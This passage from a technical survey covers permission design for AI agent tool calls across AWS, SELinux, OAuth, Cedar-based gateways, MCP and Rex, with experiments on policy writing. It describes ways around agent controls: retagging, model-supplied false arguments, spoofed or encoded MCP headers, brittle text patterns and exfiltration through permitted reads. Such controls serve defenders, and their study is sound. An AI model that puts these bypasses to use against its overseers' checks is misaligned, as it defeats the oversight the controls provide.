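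An allow statement that names an unsupported resource fails safely because it grants nothing. A deny statement with the same mistake is more dangerous because it can leave access open. For example, if one statement allows DescribeVolumes on "*" and another denies it for volume B, the denial never matches and the program can still read about volume B.

Tags offer a way to avoid naming resources one by one. A tag is a label with a value, such as project: web, which customers can attach to servers and to users. This statement lets users stop any server whose project tag matches their own:

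```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "ec2:StopInstances",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "aws:ResourceTag/project": "${aws:PrincipalTag/project}"
    }
  }
}
```

The tag-matching rule compares two entities, like the rule that a customer must own an order, and it covers new servers and employees without being edited. But it is only as reliable as the tags. Suppose Ana works on the web project and can also change tags on any server. She can't stop a payments server directly, but she can retag it as web and then stop it. Her permission to edit tags therefore lets her stop any server, although no rule explicitly grants this.

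A customer can restrict tagging with conditions, such as letting Ana tag only servers that already belong to her project. AWS makes tagging permissions easier to find by listing Tagging as a separate access level, next to List, Read, Write and Permissions management. A reviewer still has to read the tagging permissions together with the rules that depend on tags. Namespace labels in Kubernetes carry the same risk.

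### SELinux: one permission for every device command

SELinux is part of the Linux kernel and restricts what each program may do. Android uses it to confine apps. A rule names a kind of program, a kind of object and the permitted operations, such as read or write. However, programs control many devices mostly through a single system call, ioctl. The program passes ioctl an open device or network connection, a command number and possibly some data, and the driver interprets the command. Linux's manual describes ioctl as a catch-all, and SELinux used to have a single permission that covered every ioctl command.

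An Android app with a network connection might use ioctl to request the connection's type, which is harmless, or the phone's MAC address, a permanent hardware number that lets the app's maker track the user. Both requests involve the same program, object and permission, so SELinux had to allow both or neither.

In *selinux*, Vander Stoep (2015) proposed letting rules list the permitted command numbers. The graphics driver on the device Vander Stoep examined offered 34 commands, but the device used only 11. Blocking unused commands would also have prevented attackers from reaching three recently discovered driver bugs. *ioctl command whitelisting in SELinux* (Vander Stoep, 2015) adds that about 15 percent of some 500 kernel crashes happened during an ioctl call. That figure is a rough measure of how exposed ioctl was, not of how many crashes a list of permitted commands would have prevented.

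In the version that Linux adopted, a rule for the graphics driver takes two lines, here with a shortened list of commands:

```
allow      untrusted_app gpu_device:chr_file ioctl;
allowxperm untrusted_app gpu_device:chr_file ioctl { 0x902 0x907 0x913 };
```

The first line is the old permission, and the second narrows it to three commands. If an administrator writes only the first, the app can still use every command, because Vander Stoep wanted existing policies to keep working. If the administrator writes only the second, SELinux refuses every command. *Behavior of extended permissions*, by the user bauen1 (2020), reports this as one of several inconsistencies.

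This repair splits an action type rather than adding a property filter. A command is a 32-bit number, but SELinux checks only the 16 bits that identify the driver and the command within it. It treats the other bits, which describe the size and direction of the data, as arguments and ignores them. It doesn't check the data either, so a rule can't allow a command for some values and refuse it for others.

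The developers also debated whether a command is an action or an object. Joshua Brindle suggested labelling commands as objects, as the Xen system does with memory addresses and devices. Stephen Smalley replied that an early version had tried this, checking the device and the command separately, and that this was less expressive. For example, suppose a program needs to reset a camera and read a modem's status, and both devices accept both commands. Separate checks would have to permit both devices and both commands, so the program could also reset the modem.

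Brindle raised another concern, that nobody could interpret a policy full of raw numbers without knowing the drivers intimately. Vander Stoep agreed but thought the official names, such as TCSETSF, were only slightly better. After observing which commands five devices used, Vander Stoep expected that 10 to 20 named groups, such as one for ordinary network commands, would be enough. Brindle wanted the compiled policy to keep these group names so that people could also analyse the rules on a running system.

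The checks added 20 to 30 nanoseconds to a very fast call, and a tablet that made about 150,000 such calls while starting up showed no noticeable delay. The larger burden was changing the surrounding system, which required a new policy format, kernel support and updated tools.

*Enforce ioctl command whitelisting on all sockets* (Vander Stoep, 2016) removed Android's ioctl permission for most types of network connection and gave the common ones a default list of harmless commands. Individual programs could extend the list, but a neverallowxperm rule kept certain commands from ordinary apps.

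During the original discussion, Paul Moore asked for a design that could also serve other purposes. One possible use was netlink, a channel through which programs and the kernel exchange messages. SELinux sorted netlink messages into reads and writes using a table built into the kernel, much as a shop gateway might sort refunds in its own code. Developers didn't maintain the table well for newer protocols. According to *Extended Access Vector Rules*, policies have been able to list ioctl commands since kernel version 4.3 and netlink messages since version 6.13, about nine years later. Adding netlink support caused a bug in which the two sets of permissions overlapped. Weksteen fixed this in *selinux* by recording whether each set applied to ioctl commands or netlink messages.

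### OAuth: from a scope to a single payment

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their account on another service without sharing their password. The application receives an access token, and the token's scopes describe what the application may do. A scope is a short string, such as "payments".

An OAuth scope works for a request like reading somebody's profile. But suppose a shopping app asks a bank for permission to pay 45 euros to Merchant A. The scope "payments" would also cover paying 4,500 euros to Merchant B. The bank could invent a scope for each combination of amount and recipient, but the number of combinations is unlimited.

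Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, therefore define Rich Authorization Requests, which describe a permission with structured data. The 45-euro payment might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": "45.00"
  },
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "creditorAccount": {
    "iban": "DE02100100109307118603"
  }
}
```

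1. The app sends this description to the bank's authorisation server.
2. The server checks the description and asks the customer to consent to it.
3. If the customer agrees, the server issues a token linked to these details.
4. The app presents the token to the bank's payment service, which enforces the approved details.

The `type` field determines which other fields the description may contain. The server must reject a description with an unknown type, an unknown field, a missing required field or a value of the wrong kind. A misspelt field therefore causes an error, whereas in a Cedar rule without a schema it could silently disable the rule. The type serves as a typed action, and the remaining fields narrow the grant.

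The fields hold values rather than conditions. The standard has no general way to write "under 500 euros", so a bank that wants to offer such a limit has to define a field for it and write the code that enforces it.

Some fields also combine more broadly than a developer might expect. If an app lists the actions read and write and the data types contacts and photos in one description, it requests all four combinations. An app that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two descriptions. SELinux's designers avoided the same kind of over-grant by checking the command and the device together.

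Comparing two grants becomes harder. When an app renews a token, the server may need to check whether the app is asking for more than the customer approved. RFC 9396 says there is no standard way to do this, because each service gives the fields its own meaning. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. Some scopes have the same problem. Cedar's analysis, by contrast, can prove that one set of rules is stricter than another, because Cedar defines what every operator means.

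The extra detail means a bank needs one consent screen for payments and another for access to account data. It can also make web addresses very long. The descriptions pass through the customer's browser, where someone could alter them unless the app signs them or sends them directly to the server. They can also contain personal data, which encryption doesn't fully protect, because an attacker could submit the encrypted request from another device and read the details on the consent screen.

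Apps also need to know which fields a type requires. RFC 9396 lets a server publish the names of the types it supports, but not a description of their contents. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft, would let servers publish that description, so developers would no longer have to work out the fields separately with each service.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, a product leader who has built AI products for businesses, recommends the standard for limiting an agent to one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard. Vuppala points out that the standard doesn't determine what an employee may delegate, so a precise request for access to the dashboard should still fail if the employee has no right to grant it.

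### Splitting, filtering and the missing alternative

All of these repairs kept named operations rather than replacing them with a pure filter. Kubernetes' CEL rules name an operation and a resource before they test the object. AWS conditions belong to statements that list actions, and an OAuth payment description begins with its type. In Kubernetes and OAuth, software also uses the name to determine which fields to expect, as it does with a typed action in Cedar.

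The maintainers split a permission when a fairly small number of names could cover the cases, as with device commands, monitoring tasks and levels of pod security. Such a list can't cover payments, because amounts and recipients vary without limit, or the storage classes and project names that each customer invents. This is consistent with the earlier argument about counting classes. SELinux's maintainers may also have split permissions for speed, because a check has to finish within nanoseconds.

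These histories can't establish that either choice was better, because nobody ran the alternative. Kubernetes never gave its first authorisation check access to the whole object, and SELinux never filtered the data passed to ioctl. The documents don't compare security incidents before and after a repair. Many were written by people proposing a change, who had reason to dwell on the old design's faults. Systems whose coarse permissions never caused trouble don't prompt such proposals, so these four cases probably exaggerate how often coarse permissions fail. In all four systems, the requests originally came from people and ordinary programs, rather than a language model that an attacker might be steering.

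The documents do describe reliably how the mechanisms behave, including what happens when the finer rule is absent and what it still can't separate:

| System | If the finer rule is missing | Requests that remain alike |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | the full RBAC permission applies | reading objects of one kind that differ only in content |
| AWS | the statement applies without the condition | calls that differ only in a resource the action doesn't accept |
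| SELinux | every command is available | the same command with different data |
| OAuth | any broad scope in the token still applies | requests that differ only in a fact the type has no field for |

The middle column matters for a shop that already lets its agent call process_refund and wants to add a limit. If the shop keeps the broad permission and puts the limit in a separate check, the agent can issue refunds of any size when that check is missing or broken. If a single permit rule contains both the action and the limit, deleting that rule stops all refunds.

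## Agent systems in use: how a tool call becomes a policy request

A permit rule can contain the shop's refund limit only if the request that reaches the engine includes the amount. Four products that check tool calls with Cedar build this request in different ways:

- AgentCore, Amazon's platform, checks calls in a gateway between agents and their tools.
- Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, checks calls inside the agent's own program, just before a tool runs.
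- ToolHive, an open-source platform from the company Stacklok, runs MCP servers and checks calls on their way to them.
- Redpanda, a data-streaming company, offers a platform called Agentic Data Plane, which connects agents to MCP servers.

### One refund, four requests

Suppose Ana, who works in customer support, asks the agent to refund $450 on order 12345. The agent's call to process_refund includes Ana's access token, which contains claims (signed statements about her, such as her role). The table shows the resulting policy requests, based on AWS's *Schema constraints*, Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference* and Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*.

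| | AgentCore | Strands | ToolHive | Redpanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ana, with her claims as tags | Ana | Ana, with her claims as attributes | Ana, with her groups and teams |
| Action | `RefundTool___process_refund` | `process_refund` | `call_tool` | `McpServerTool.call` |
| Resource | the gateway | a constant, `agent` | the tool process_refund | the tool process_refund, inside its server |
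| Order and amount | in `context.input` | in `context.input` | `arg_order` and `arg_amount`, on the tool and in the context | absent |
| Other facts | none | the hour, a call count, fields the developer adds | the tool's annotations | the server's tags, the caller's network address |

In AgentCore, the shop's rule combines the tool's name with a condition on the amount:

```
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
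    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/shop"
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

AgentCore generates a schema from the gateway's list of tools. This makes each tool a typed action, so Cedar's validator can check a rule against that tool's arguments. The comparison with 500 works only if the tool declares the amount as a whole number. AgentCore turns the general "number" type into a Cedar decimal, which needs a different comparison, `context.input.amount.lessThan(decimal("500.0"))`.

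The resource is always a gateway, so naming it in a rule helps only a company with several gateways, such as one for testing and one for live orders. Rule authors can't define an entity type for orders or add facts to the context, so they can't write `resource.owner == principal`. The shop could instead add the customer's account number to the tool's arguments and compare it with a claim in the customer's token, but the tool would still have to confirm that the order belongs to that account. The shop can't write a separate rule for every order either, because AWS's *Policy Overview* gives a limit of 1,000 policies per engine.

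In Strands, every request has the same resource, so specifying the resource as well as the action adds no information. Any finer distinction needs a condition. The developer can supply a function that adds fields to the context, such as the user's role. If it added each employee's refund limit, a single rule could compare the refund amount with that limit.

ToolHive uses one action for all tool calls but makes the tool the resource:

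```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"call_tool",
    resource == Tool::"process_refund"
)
when { resource.arg_amount < 500 };
```

Together, `call_tool` and `process_refund` identify the same calls as AgentCore's action does alone. But because the tool is an entity, it can have attributes and belong to groups. For example, administrators can record who owns each tool and write one rule that lets owners call their own tools.

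ToolHive passes text, numbers and true-or-false arguments to Cedar, but for a list or a nested object it passes only the fact that the argument is present. If the shop added a tool that refunds a list of orders, no ToolHive rule could test the amounts in the list. AgentCore keeps more of this information. For example, one of AWS's sample rules for it refuses a discount if the list of product types includes limited editions.

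TrueFoundry, another vendor, comes closer to a pure catch-all action. Its action is `execute_tool`, its resource is the MCP server, and the tool's name and arguments are in the context. A sample rule tests whether the set of arguments contains a particular key and value. Such a rule could match a refund of exactly $450, but not every refund under $500, because Cedar can't apply a comparison to the members of a set.

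### Redpanda's separate limits on arguments

Redpanda builds each action from an entity type and a verb, such as `Agent.get` or `McpServerTool.call`. Its Cedar rules can check the caller, the requested tool and the tags an administrator has put on the tool's server. They can't check the amount of a refund, so refunds of $40 and $40,000 get the same decision.

Redpanda checks arguments in a second layer, which *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* (2026) describes as a preview feature. An administrator can set a minimum and maximum for a number, a pattern or a list of allowed values for text, and a maximum length for a list. The gateway rejects a call outside these limits and reports which argument was at fault. It also adds the limits to the input schema that agents receive, so a model can see the maximum refund, for example, before it makes a call.

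Like Kubernetes' admission rules, this second layer narrows a permission that another system has already granted. As with those rules, an administrator can save a limit that isn't enforced. If the gateway doesn't enforce data policies, the refund limit has no effect on live calls, and Redpanda shows a "Not enforced here" badge. The limits can apply to everyone or to named users, but not yet to groups, so a shop with ten refund limits would have to list the employees who have each one.

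Principals in Redpanda have groups but no attributes. The documentation recommends expressing a fact such as an employee's region as a group, for example `region/eu`. This works well for a handful of regions, but numbers present the same problem as they do with action types, because each value needs its own name.

In Redpanda, every verb is also a group of actions, so `get` covers the `get` action of every entity type. A permit rule that uses such a group must also specify the resource type. Otherwise the permission would widen whenever Redpanda added a new type with that verb. Forbid rules don't need this restriction, because widening them only blocks more actions.

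A rule based on tags can still permit more than its author expects. A tool inherits the tags of its server, so one rule can let the payments team call every tool on servers tagged `team=payments`. If the author leaves out both the action and the resource type, the rule also lets the team create credentials for any agent with that tag and read other people's conversations with that agent.

### Tools that share a name

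A rule on a tool's name has to identify one tool, but different tools can share a name. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that names be unique within a server, though two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. It advises gateways that combine several servers to distinguish such tools, for instance by adding a prefix for each server. It warns against using the server's declared name to distinguish them, since two servers may declare the same one.

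In Redpanda, a rule that forbids `execute_query` covers every tool of that name on every server unless a condition limits it to one server. Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes the same behaviour. This is usually harmless in a forbid rule, but a permit rule could let an agent call an untrusted server's tool because it has the same name as a trusted one.

ToolHive offers a safer way to cover a whole server. When it combines several servers behind one address, it records which server each tool came from, and a rule can name that server. ToolHive gets this information from its own configuration, so renaming a tool doesn't affect the rule. Composite tools are an exception because they run several steps, possibly on different servers, and ToolHive does not authorise each step separately. If a shop forbids trainees from using the payments server but another rule permits a composite tool, the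 tool can call the payments server on a trainee's behalf. Stacklok recommends putting the restriction into the permit rules and authorising composite tools by name.

### Who supplies each property

A condition is only as reliable as the source of the value it tests:

| Property | Supplied by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's role | the login system, in a signed token | a rule misreads the claim |
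| "This tool only reads data" | the tool's publisher | a mistake or a lie |
| Amount, order number | the model | manipulation or error |
| A server's tags | an administrator | somebody retags the server |
| Session fields in Strands | the application's code | a missing or misspelt value |

A single rule often mixes these sources. In a bulk-discount rule from AWS, the customer's tier comes from the token and the number of items comes from the model. Testing that number is safe only if the tool acts on the same number.

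The same AWS article's rule against refunds on orders more than 90 days old is less reliable, because it reads the order date from the tool's arguments, which the model supplies. If the tool looks up the order by its number and ignores the date in the call, a manipulated model can get a refund on a year-old order by entering last week's date. The shop could prevent this by having the tool reject a date that differs from its records, but then the tool might as well enforce the 90-day limit itself.

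Claims in a signed token are harder to falsify, but a rule can still match them incorrectly. A token's scopes may arrive as one piece of text, such as "refund:write admin:read", or as a list, depending on the login system. A rule that searches the text for `*refund:write*` would also match a scope called "refund:write-draft". ToolHive can split the text into a set so that a rule can check for the exact scope. In AgentCore, callers who log in through Amazon's own identity system have no tags, so a rule has to match their identifier. AWS's *Common policy patterns* gives a rule that blocks a whole account by searching for its number anywhere in the identifier, but recommends an exact match for allowing a single role.

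The products also differ in whether their rules can distinguish Ana from an agent acting for her. In Redpanda, an agent that works for a user makes its requests as that user. Those requests come from inside Redpanda's environment, so their network address doesn't show where Ana is, and a rule that admits only addresses in the shop's office would block her agent. ToolHive can read nested claims, including a standard one that identifies who is acting on a user's behalf. If the login system includes that claim, a rule can depend on both the user and the agent.

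Strands leaves more to the application. Its documentation gives the example of a deploy tool that agents may use only in test environments. The recommended rule permits the call only if the environment field is "staging" or "dev". A rule that refused "production" would allow the call if the value were missing or if it were "prod". The developer also chooses what happens when the code that supplies such fields fails. By default Strands raises an error, but one setting lets the tool call go ahead.

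Three of the products are stricter than plain Cedar, which skips rules that cause errors. Strands and ToolHive deny the call if evaluating the rules causes an error, and Redpanda denies the request if a forbid rule fails. In Strands and ToolHive, a ban on refunds of $500 or more should therefore also stop a refund with no amount.

Under the stricter approach, one careless rule can block legitimate work, which is the drawback that worried Cedar's designers. Redpanda describes a rule that forbids read access to agents tagged as confidential. If the rule reads the tag without first checking that it exists, it fails on every untagged agent and so blocks read access to all of them. Redpanda's validation prevents users from saving the rule in that form.

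### Annotations from the tool's publisher

MCP lets a server describe each tool with four yes-or-no hints, called annotations: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems. A tool without annotations counts as the riskiest kind, one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems.

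The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how the maintainers arrived at this rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They recommend using hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, or as one input among several to a policy engine. Guarantees should come from authorisation, network controls or sandboxes.

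ToolHive makes the hints available to Cedar as attributes of the tool, and Stacklok's *Enforcing MCP tool annotation policies with Cedar* shows how to permit every tool marked read-only:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when { resource has readOnlyHint && resource.readOnlyHint == true };
```

Stacklok presents this as an improvement on lists of tool names because new read-only tools become available without any change to the rules. A new tool wrongly labelled read-only also becomes available. ToolHive reads the hints from the server's list of tools, not from the call, so the server's publisher can change them but the model and the client cannot. Stacklok checks where the servers in its registry come from, and in May 2026 it was extending these checks to compare annotations with source code.

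ToolHive doesn't apply MCP's cautious defaults to missing hints. If the publisher leaves out `destructiveHint`, the attribute doesn't exist. A rule that forbids tools whose hint is present and true therefore doesn't block unannotated tools, although MCP's default would treat them as destructive. The shop can avoid this gap by forbidding every tool unless its hint is present and false.

Even an accurate annotation may not describe the risk that matters to the shop. Stacklok's "safe tools" profile permits tools that only read data, and tools that are neither destructive nor in contact with the outside world. A publisher could fairly say that process_refund deletes nothing and works only with the shop's own payment system. The profile would then let the agent issue refunds of any size. A permit rule on annotations applies to every call to the tool, so the shop would still need a rule on the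 amount.

Risk also depends on which tools an agent can combine. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe for an agent that can't send anything out, but much less so for one that can. No annotation on the search tool can record this difference. Many servers publish no annotations. In March 2026, contributors had five open proposals for new or related annotations, including labels for trust and sensitivity.

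### Hiding tools from the list

A gateway can use the same rules to decide which tools to show an agent. This is difficult because the agent requests the list before choosing any arguments. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that a user sees a tool if the rules would permit that user to call it in at least some circumstances.

AgentCore uses partial evaluation to decide which tools to list. Suppose only support staff may issue refunds, and only under $500. Ana works in support, so for her agent the rule reduces to `amount < 500`. Some amounts satisfy it, so the gateway lists `process_refund`. For a warehouse employee's agent, the rule reduces to false whatever the amount, so the gateway leaves the tool out.

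Hiding a tool keeps the model from making calls that would be refused, but it adds little protection against someone who already knows the tool's name.

ToolHive filters the list of tools by running its ordinary check on each one. If that check runs without arguments, a rule that permits only refunds under $500 can't match, and process_refund would disappear from the list for everyone who depends on that rule. A shop that uses ToolHive should test this before relying on such a limit. By default, Redpanda lets every agent list the tools on every server, including tools the agent isn't allowed to call. An administrator can use a forbid rule to hide a server's tools from agents, but can't hide only some of them this way because the listing action applies to the whole server.

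MCP allows the tool list to depend on the caller's authorisation, but the list must not change as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. A gateway can therefore hide send_email from trainees, but it shouldn't remove the tool from the list once an agent has read a payment record. To enforce a temporal rule such as Dogwood's, the gateway has to refuse the call to send_email.

MCP servers can also offer documents (which the protocol calls resources) and ready-made prompts, which rules on tools don't cover. AgentCore's policies cover only tools, and its gateway always allows requests for documents and prompts. If the shop published its customer records as MCP documents, none of its AgentCore rules would protect them. ToolHive checks these requests, but before version 0.51.0 two related kinds of request, completions and subscriptions, bypassed its rules.

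### Reading a call's headers

The headers that MCP introduced in July 2026 let a gateway apply some rules without opening the body of a message. A call to a version of the refund tool that takes its amount in cents might carry these headers:

```
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: process_refund
Mcp-Param-AmountCents: 45000
```

A tool call must include the first two `Mcp-` headers. The last appears only if the tool's publisher has marked that argument in the input schema. Ordinary network equipment can already read headers. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026), which proposed the change, found that 9 of 11 popular rate-limiting products could work with headers.

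A malicious client could write get_order in the header and process_refund in the body. A gateway that reads only the header would let the call through, and the server would pay the refund. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers and reject the request if they differ. The server must also reject a call if a marked argument is in the body but missing from the headers.

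The gateway relies on the server to make this comparison, but servers that use an older version of MCP are not required to make it. The specification recommends that gateways check the version header before applying a policy to the other headers, and refuse the request if the version is too old or missing.

Clients use Base64, a way of writing any data in plain letters and digits, to encode names and values that contain unusual characters. A gateway has to decode these before comparing them with a rule. Otherwise, a malicious client might get around a ban on process_refund by encoding the name, since the server would decode it and find that it matches the body. A list of permitted names would fail more safely, because the encoded name wouldn't be on it.

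Headers make some rules much cheaper to check than others:

| Rule | Can the gateway check it without the body? |
|---|---|
| Only support staff may call process_refund | yes, from the tool's name and the access token |
| Each user may send 100 emails an hour | yes, by counting calls to send_email |
| An agent may query only the European database | yes, if the publisher marks the region |
| Refunds must be under $500 | only if the amount is a whole number and the publisher marks it |
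| Every recipient in a list must be a customer | no, because headers can't carry items from a list |
| A query must not change data | no, unless the whole query is in a header |

The last case is technically possible because a query is text, but queries can be long and may contain personal data. Under MCP's guidance, publishers should not mark sensitive arguments, because every intermediary on the network can read the headers. This concern also applies to email addresses.

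For rules on properties, the tool's publisher decides which arguments a gateway can read from headers, with little processing. A company that buys in its tools may want to limit an argument that the publisher hasn't marked for a header. There are also no headers when a tool server runs as a local program on the agent's machine. In either case, the software that checks the call can still read the arguments in full, as AgentCore and ToolHive do.

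### Typed operations instead of a shell

Amazon's Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, checks each operation as a script carries it out, so it doesn't have to predict what a shell command will do. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex as open-source software for administering servers, for instance by reading logs, checking disk space or restarting a service.

An agent writes its script in Rhai, a small programming language with no built-in access to the computer. The script can reach files and other parts of the system only through operations that Rex provides, such as `open`, `read` and `write`. Before each operation, Rex uses Cedar to check whether the policy permits that action on that resource. The server's owner writes the policy separately from the script.

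AWS gives an example in which the policy permits opening and reading files:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action in [
        file_system::Action::"open",
        file_system::Action::"read"
    ],
    resource
);
```

The script tries to write a greeting to `/tmp/hello.txt` and then read it back. Rex refuses the first step because the policy doesn't permit the action `create` on that file. The agent receives the refusal as an error, so it can try another approach that the policy permits. Once the owner adds `create` and `write` to the policy, the same script runs to the end.

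Rules on action types are more informative here than in AgentCore, because the resource is the file itself rather than the gateway. The engine also receives the file's name at the moment of use, so the check still applies if a script builds the name from several pieces or reads it from another file. By contrast, rules that match patterns in a command's text have to anticipate every way of writing the same operation.

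With Rex, an agent can't run existing command-line programs unless Rex offers an equivalent operation, so somebody has to write new operations as needs arise. Rex can also refuse an operation halfway through a script. If a script deletes an old settings file and is then refused permission to create the new one, the server is left with neither. Tether avoids this problem by holding back a command's effects until it has checked them all.

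Rex checks each operation separately, so permission to read a file doesn't control where its contents go. If the owner permits reading every file and writing to a shared folder, a script can copy a password file into that folder using only permitted operations. The owner could prevent this by limiting the read permission to log files.

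## Experiments on policy writing: clinical rules as typed actions and as text filters

An agent's operator has to turn requirements such as "it may only read the logs" into rules that an engine can evaluate. Most organisations already have such requirements in plain language, in staff handbooks or in the agent's instructions, and language models can translate them into Cedar or Rego. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well this works. The one on an assistant for medical records is the most useful for comparing the two designs, because its published rules use both a catch-all action and typed actions.

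### Which written rules an engine can enforce

Some instructions can't be written as a policy in any language. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) sorted the written rules for three test agents by whether ordinary program code could guarantee them. They left out rules that the agent's behaviour couldn't satisfy or break, and sentences that only gave information.

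| Agent | Rules considered | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |

Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 need only simple measures, such as checking the arguments of a call or making the user confirm it. The other five, all medical, need constraints on the order of calls or the flow of data, which languages like Dogwood and Tether are designed to express.

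The 33 rules that code can't enforce fall into four groups:

- Rules on manner, such as staying neutral.
- Rules against making things up.
- Rules on the course of a conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before asking about the trip.
- Rules that need judgement, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

Rewording a rule can move it out of the last group. For example, the airline could block its compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". An engine can check that, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble".

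The medical rules are the least natural of the three sets, because no clinician wrote them. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 from a description of the assistant and its tools. The researchers got the other 38 by sampling and merging 5,138 candidates from an automated hazard analysis. Of these 88 rules, 31 were not rules for the agent. Hong and colleagues wrote checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. One more already had a check, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

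Without these checks, an agent running on GPT-5 broke at least one of the 23 rules in 23 percent of ordinary tasks, although its instructions contained the whole policy. The checks reduced this to zero by construction, and the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 59 to 67 percent. The researchers attribute the increase to the error message that a refused call returns, which lets the agent try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

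Some of the checks are weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests. To make sure customers could cancel only their own tickets, the researchers added a user ID to the arguments of the cancellation tool and compared it with the ticket's owner. But the model fills in that ID, so a manipulated model could enter the owner's ID and pass the check unless the tool also compares the ID with the login.

### One clinical policy in two designs

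Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, fed the same 88 rules to a pipeline that writes policies in Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the policies. Cedar's tools then check for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, and policies that conflict or have no effect, and the model has up to three attempts to correct any problems. Finally, a smaller model judges whether the policies match the original text. For a fair comparison with Hong's team, Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy rules from the code of that team's tool server.

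The appendix lists 39 forbid rules, plus one permit rule that allows everything else. According to their annotations, 19 of the forbid rules come from the written policy and 20 from the server's code. Comments in the files mention later clean-ups, so the printed rules are probably not the pipeline's first output.

The researchers then replayed recorded runs of the medical assistant through Cedar. For some tools, each recorded call became two authorisation requests. One used a catch-all action, PreToolUse, with all the arguments in a single piece of text. The other used a typed action for that tool, with selected arguments as separate fields. In shortened form, the schema declares them like this:

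```
action "PreToolUse" appliesTo {
    principal: [Agent, User],
    resource: [Tool],
    context: { tool: String, arguments: String }
};

action "ToolCall::get_observation" appliesTo {
    principal: [Agent, User],
    resource: [Tool],
    context: { input: { _count: Long } }
};
```

An observation is a measurement in a patient's record, such as blood pressure, and `_count` is the number of observations to fetch. In both designs the resource is the tool, not the patient, so facts about the patient have to go into the context as well. Cedar's *Don’t use the context field to hold information about the principal* advises against this and recommends attaching facts about a resource to the resource and keeping the context for the request, including its parameters.

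Of the 39 forbid rules, 21 test typed fields, 7 search the text of the arguments, and 11 rely on yes/no facts about the session.

The appendix contradicts itself on whether the typed requests were in use. The schema's opening comment describes them as preparation for a later version and PreToolUse as the active path, but headings further down mark the typed actions as active. The opening comment is probably out of date, because the published counts show one typed rule firing 280 times and another 139 times.

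### What a text pattern can and cannot test

The policy lets the assistant read patient data only for patient care, and the tools that read data take the purpose as an argument. The rule searches for it in the text, here in slightly simplified form:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PreToolUse", resource)
when {
    context.arguments like "*\"purpose\":\"*" &&
    !(context.arguments like "*\"purpose\":\"patient care\"*")
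};
```

An asterisk matches any text, and a backslash marks a quotation mark inside the pattern. The rule therefore blocks a call if its arguments include a purpose but not the purpose "patient care". Whether this works depends on how the software writes the JSON:

| Text of the argument | Decision | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| `"purpose":"research"` | blocked | yes |
| `"purpose": "research"` | allowed | no |
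| `"purpose":"Patient care"` | blocked | no |

The second line differs from the first only by a space, but the pattern no longer matches, so the general permit rule lets the call through. Python's standard function for writing JSON adds this space by default. The replay software wrote compact JSON, so the problem didn't arise in the experiment. If a later version changed the format, the rule would stop working without warning.

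Rules that require certain text to be present can block valid records. One rule blocks any new record unless its text contains `"subject":{"reference":"Patient/`, which links the record to a patient. JSON fields can appear in any order, so a record that gives the patient's name before the reference is just as valid, but the rule blocks it. A pattern also can't check where in a call the text occurs, so if a call contained two nested records and only one had a proper subject, the rule would accept both.

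Spelling causes further gaps. A rule against unrequested urgency lists `stat` (the medical term for "immediately"), `STAT`, `urgent`, `asap` and `ASAP`, but would miss `URGENT`.

Sondera, the company where Mondl and colleagues work, uses the same technique in a sample rule for its open-source agent software. The rule blocks any call whose arguments contain `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders without asking for confirmation. It allows `rm -fr`, which does the same thing, but blocks an email that warns a colleague about the command. A search for the word DELETE in a query has the same two problems.

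Numbers show the difference between the designs most clearly. The policy tells the assistant to retrieve only what it needs, which became a limit of 50 results per query:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ToolCall::get_observation", resource)
when { context.input has _count && context.input._count > 50 };
```

The printed rule covers four tools that retrieve data. According to a comment, an earlier version searched the text for particular numbers and so missed others, such as 75 and 1,000. Cedar's patterns offer no better way to match numbers, because the asterisk matches any characters. For example, `"_count":1*` would match 1, 10 and 100.

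The typed comparison is exact, but its limit of 50 appears in neither the clinical policy nor the code of Hong's server, and is described in the comments as a heuristic. The rule fired 139 times in the replays, so this limit, which no clinician set, noticeably affects the results.

### Derived attributes in practice

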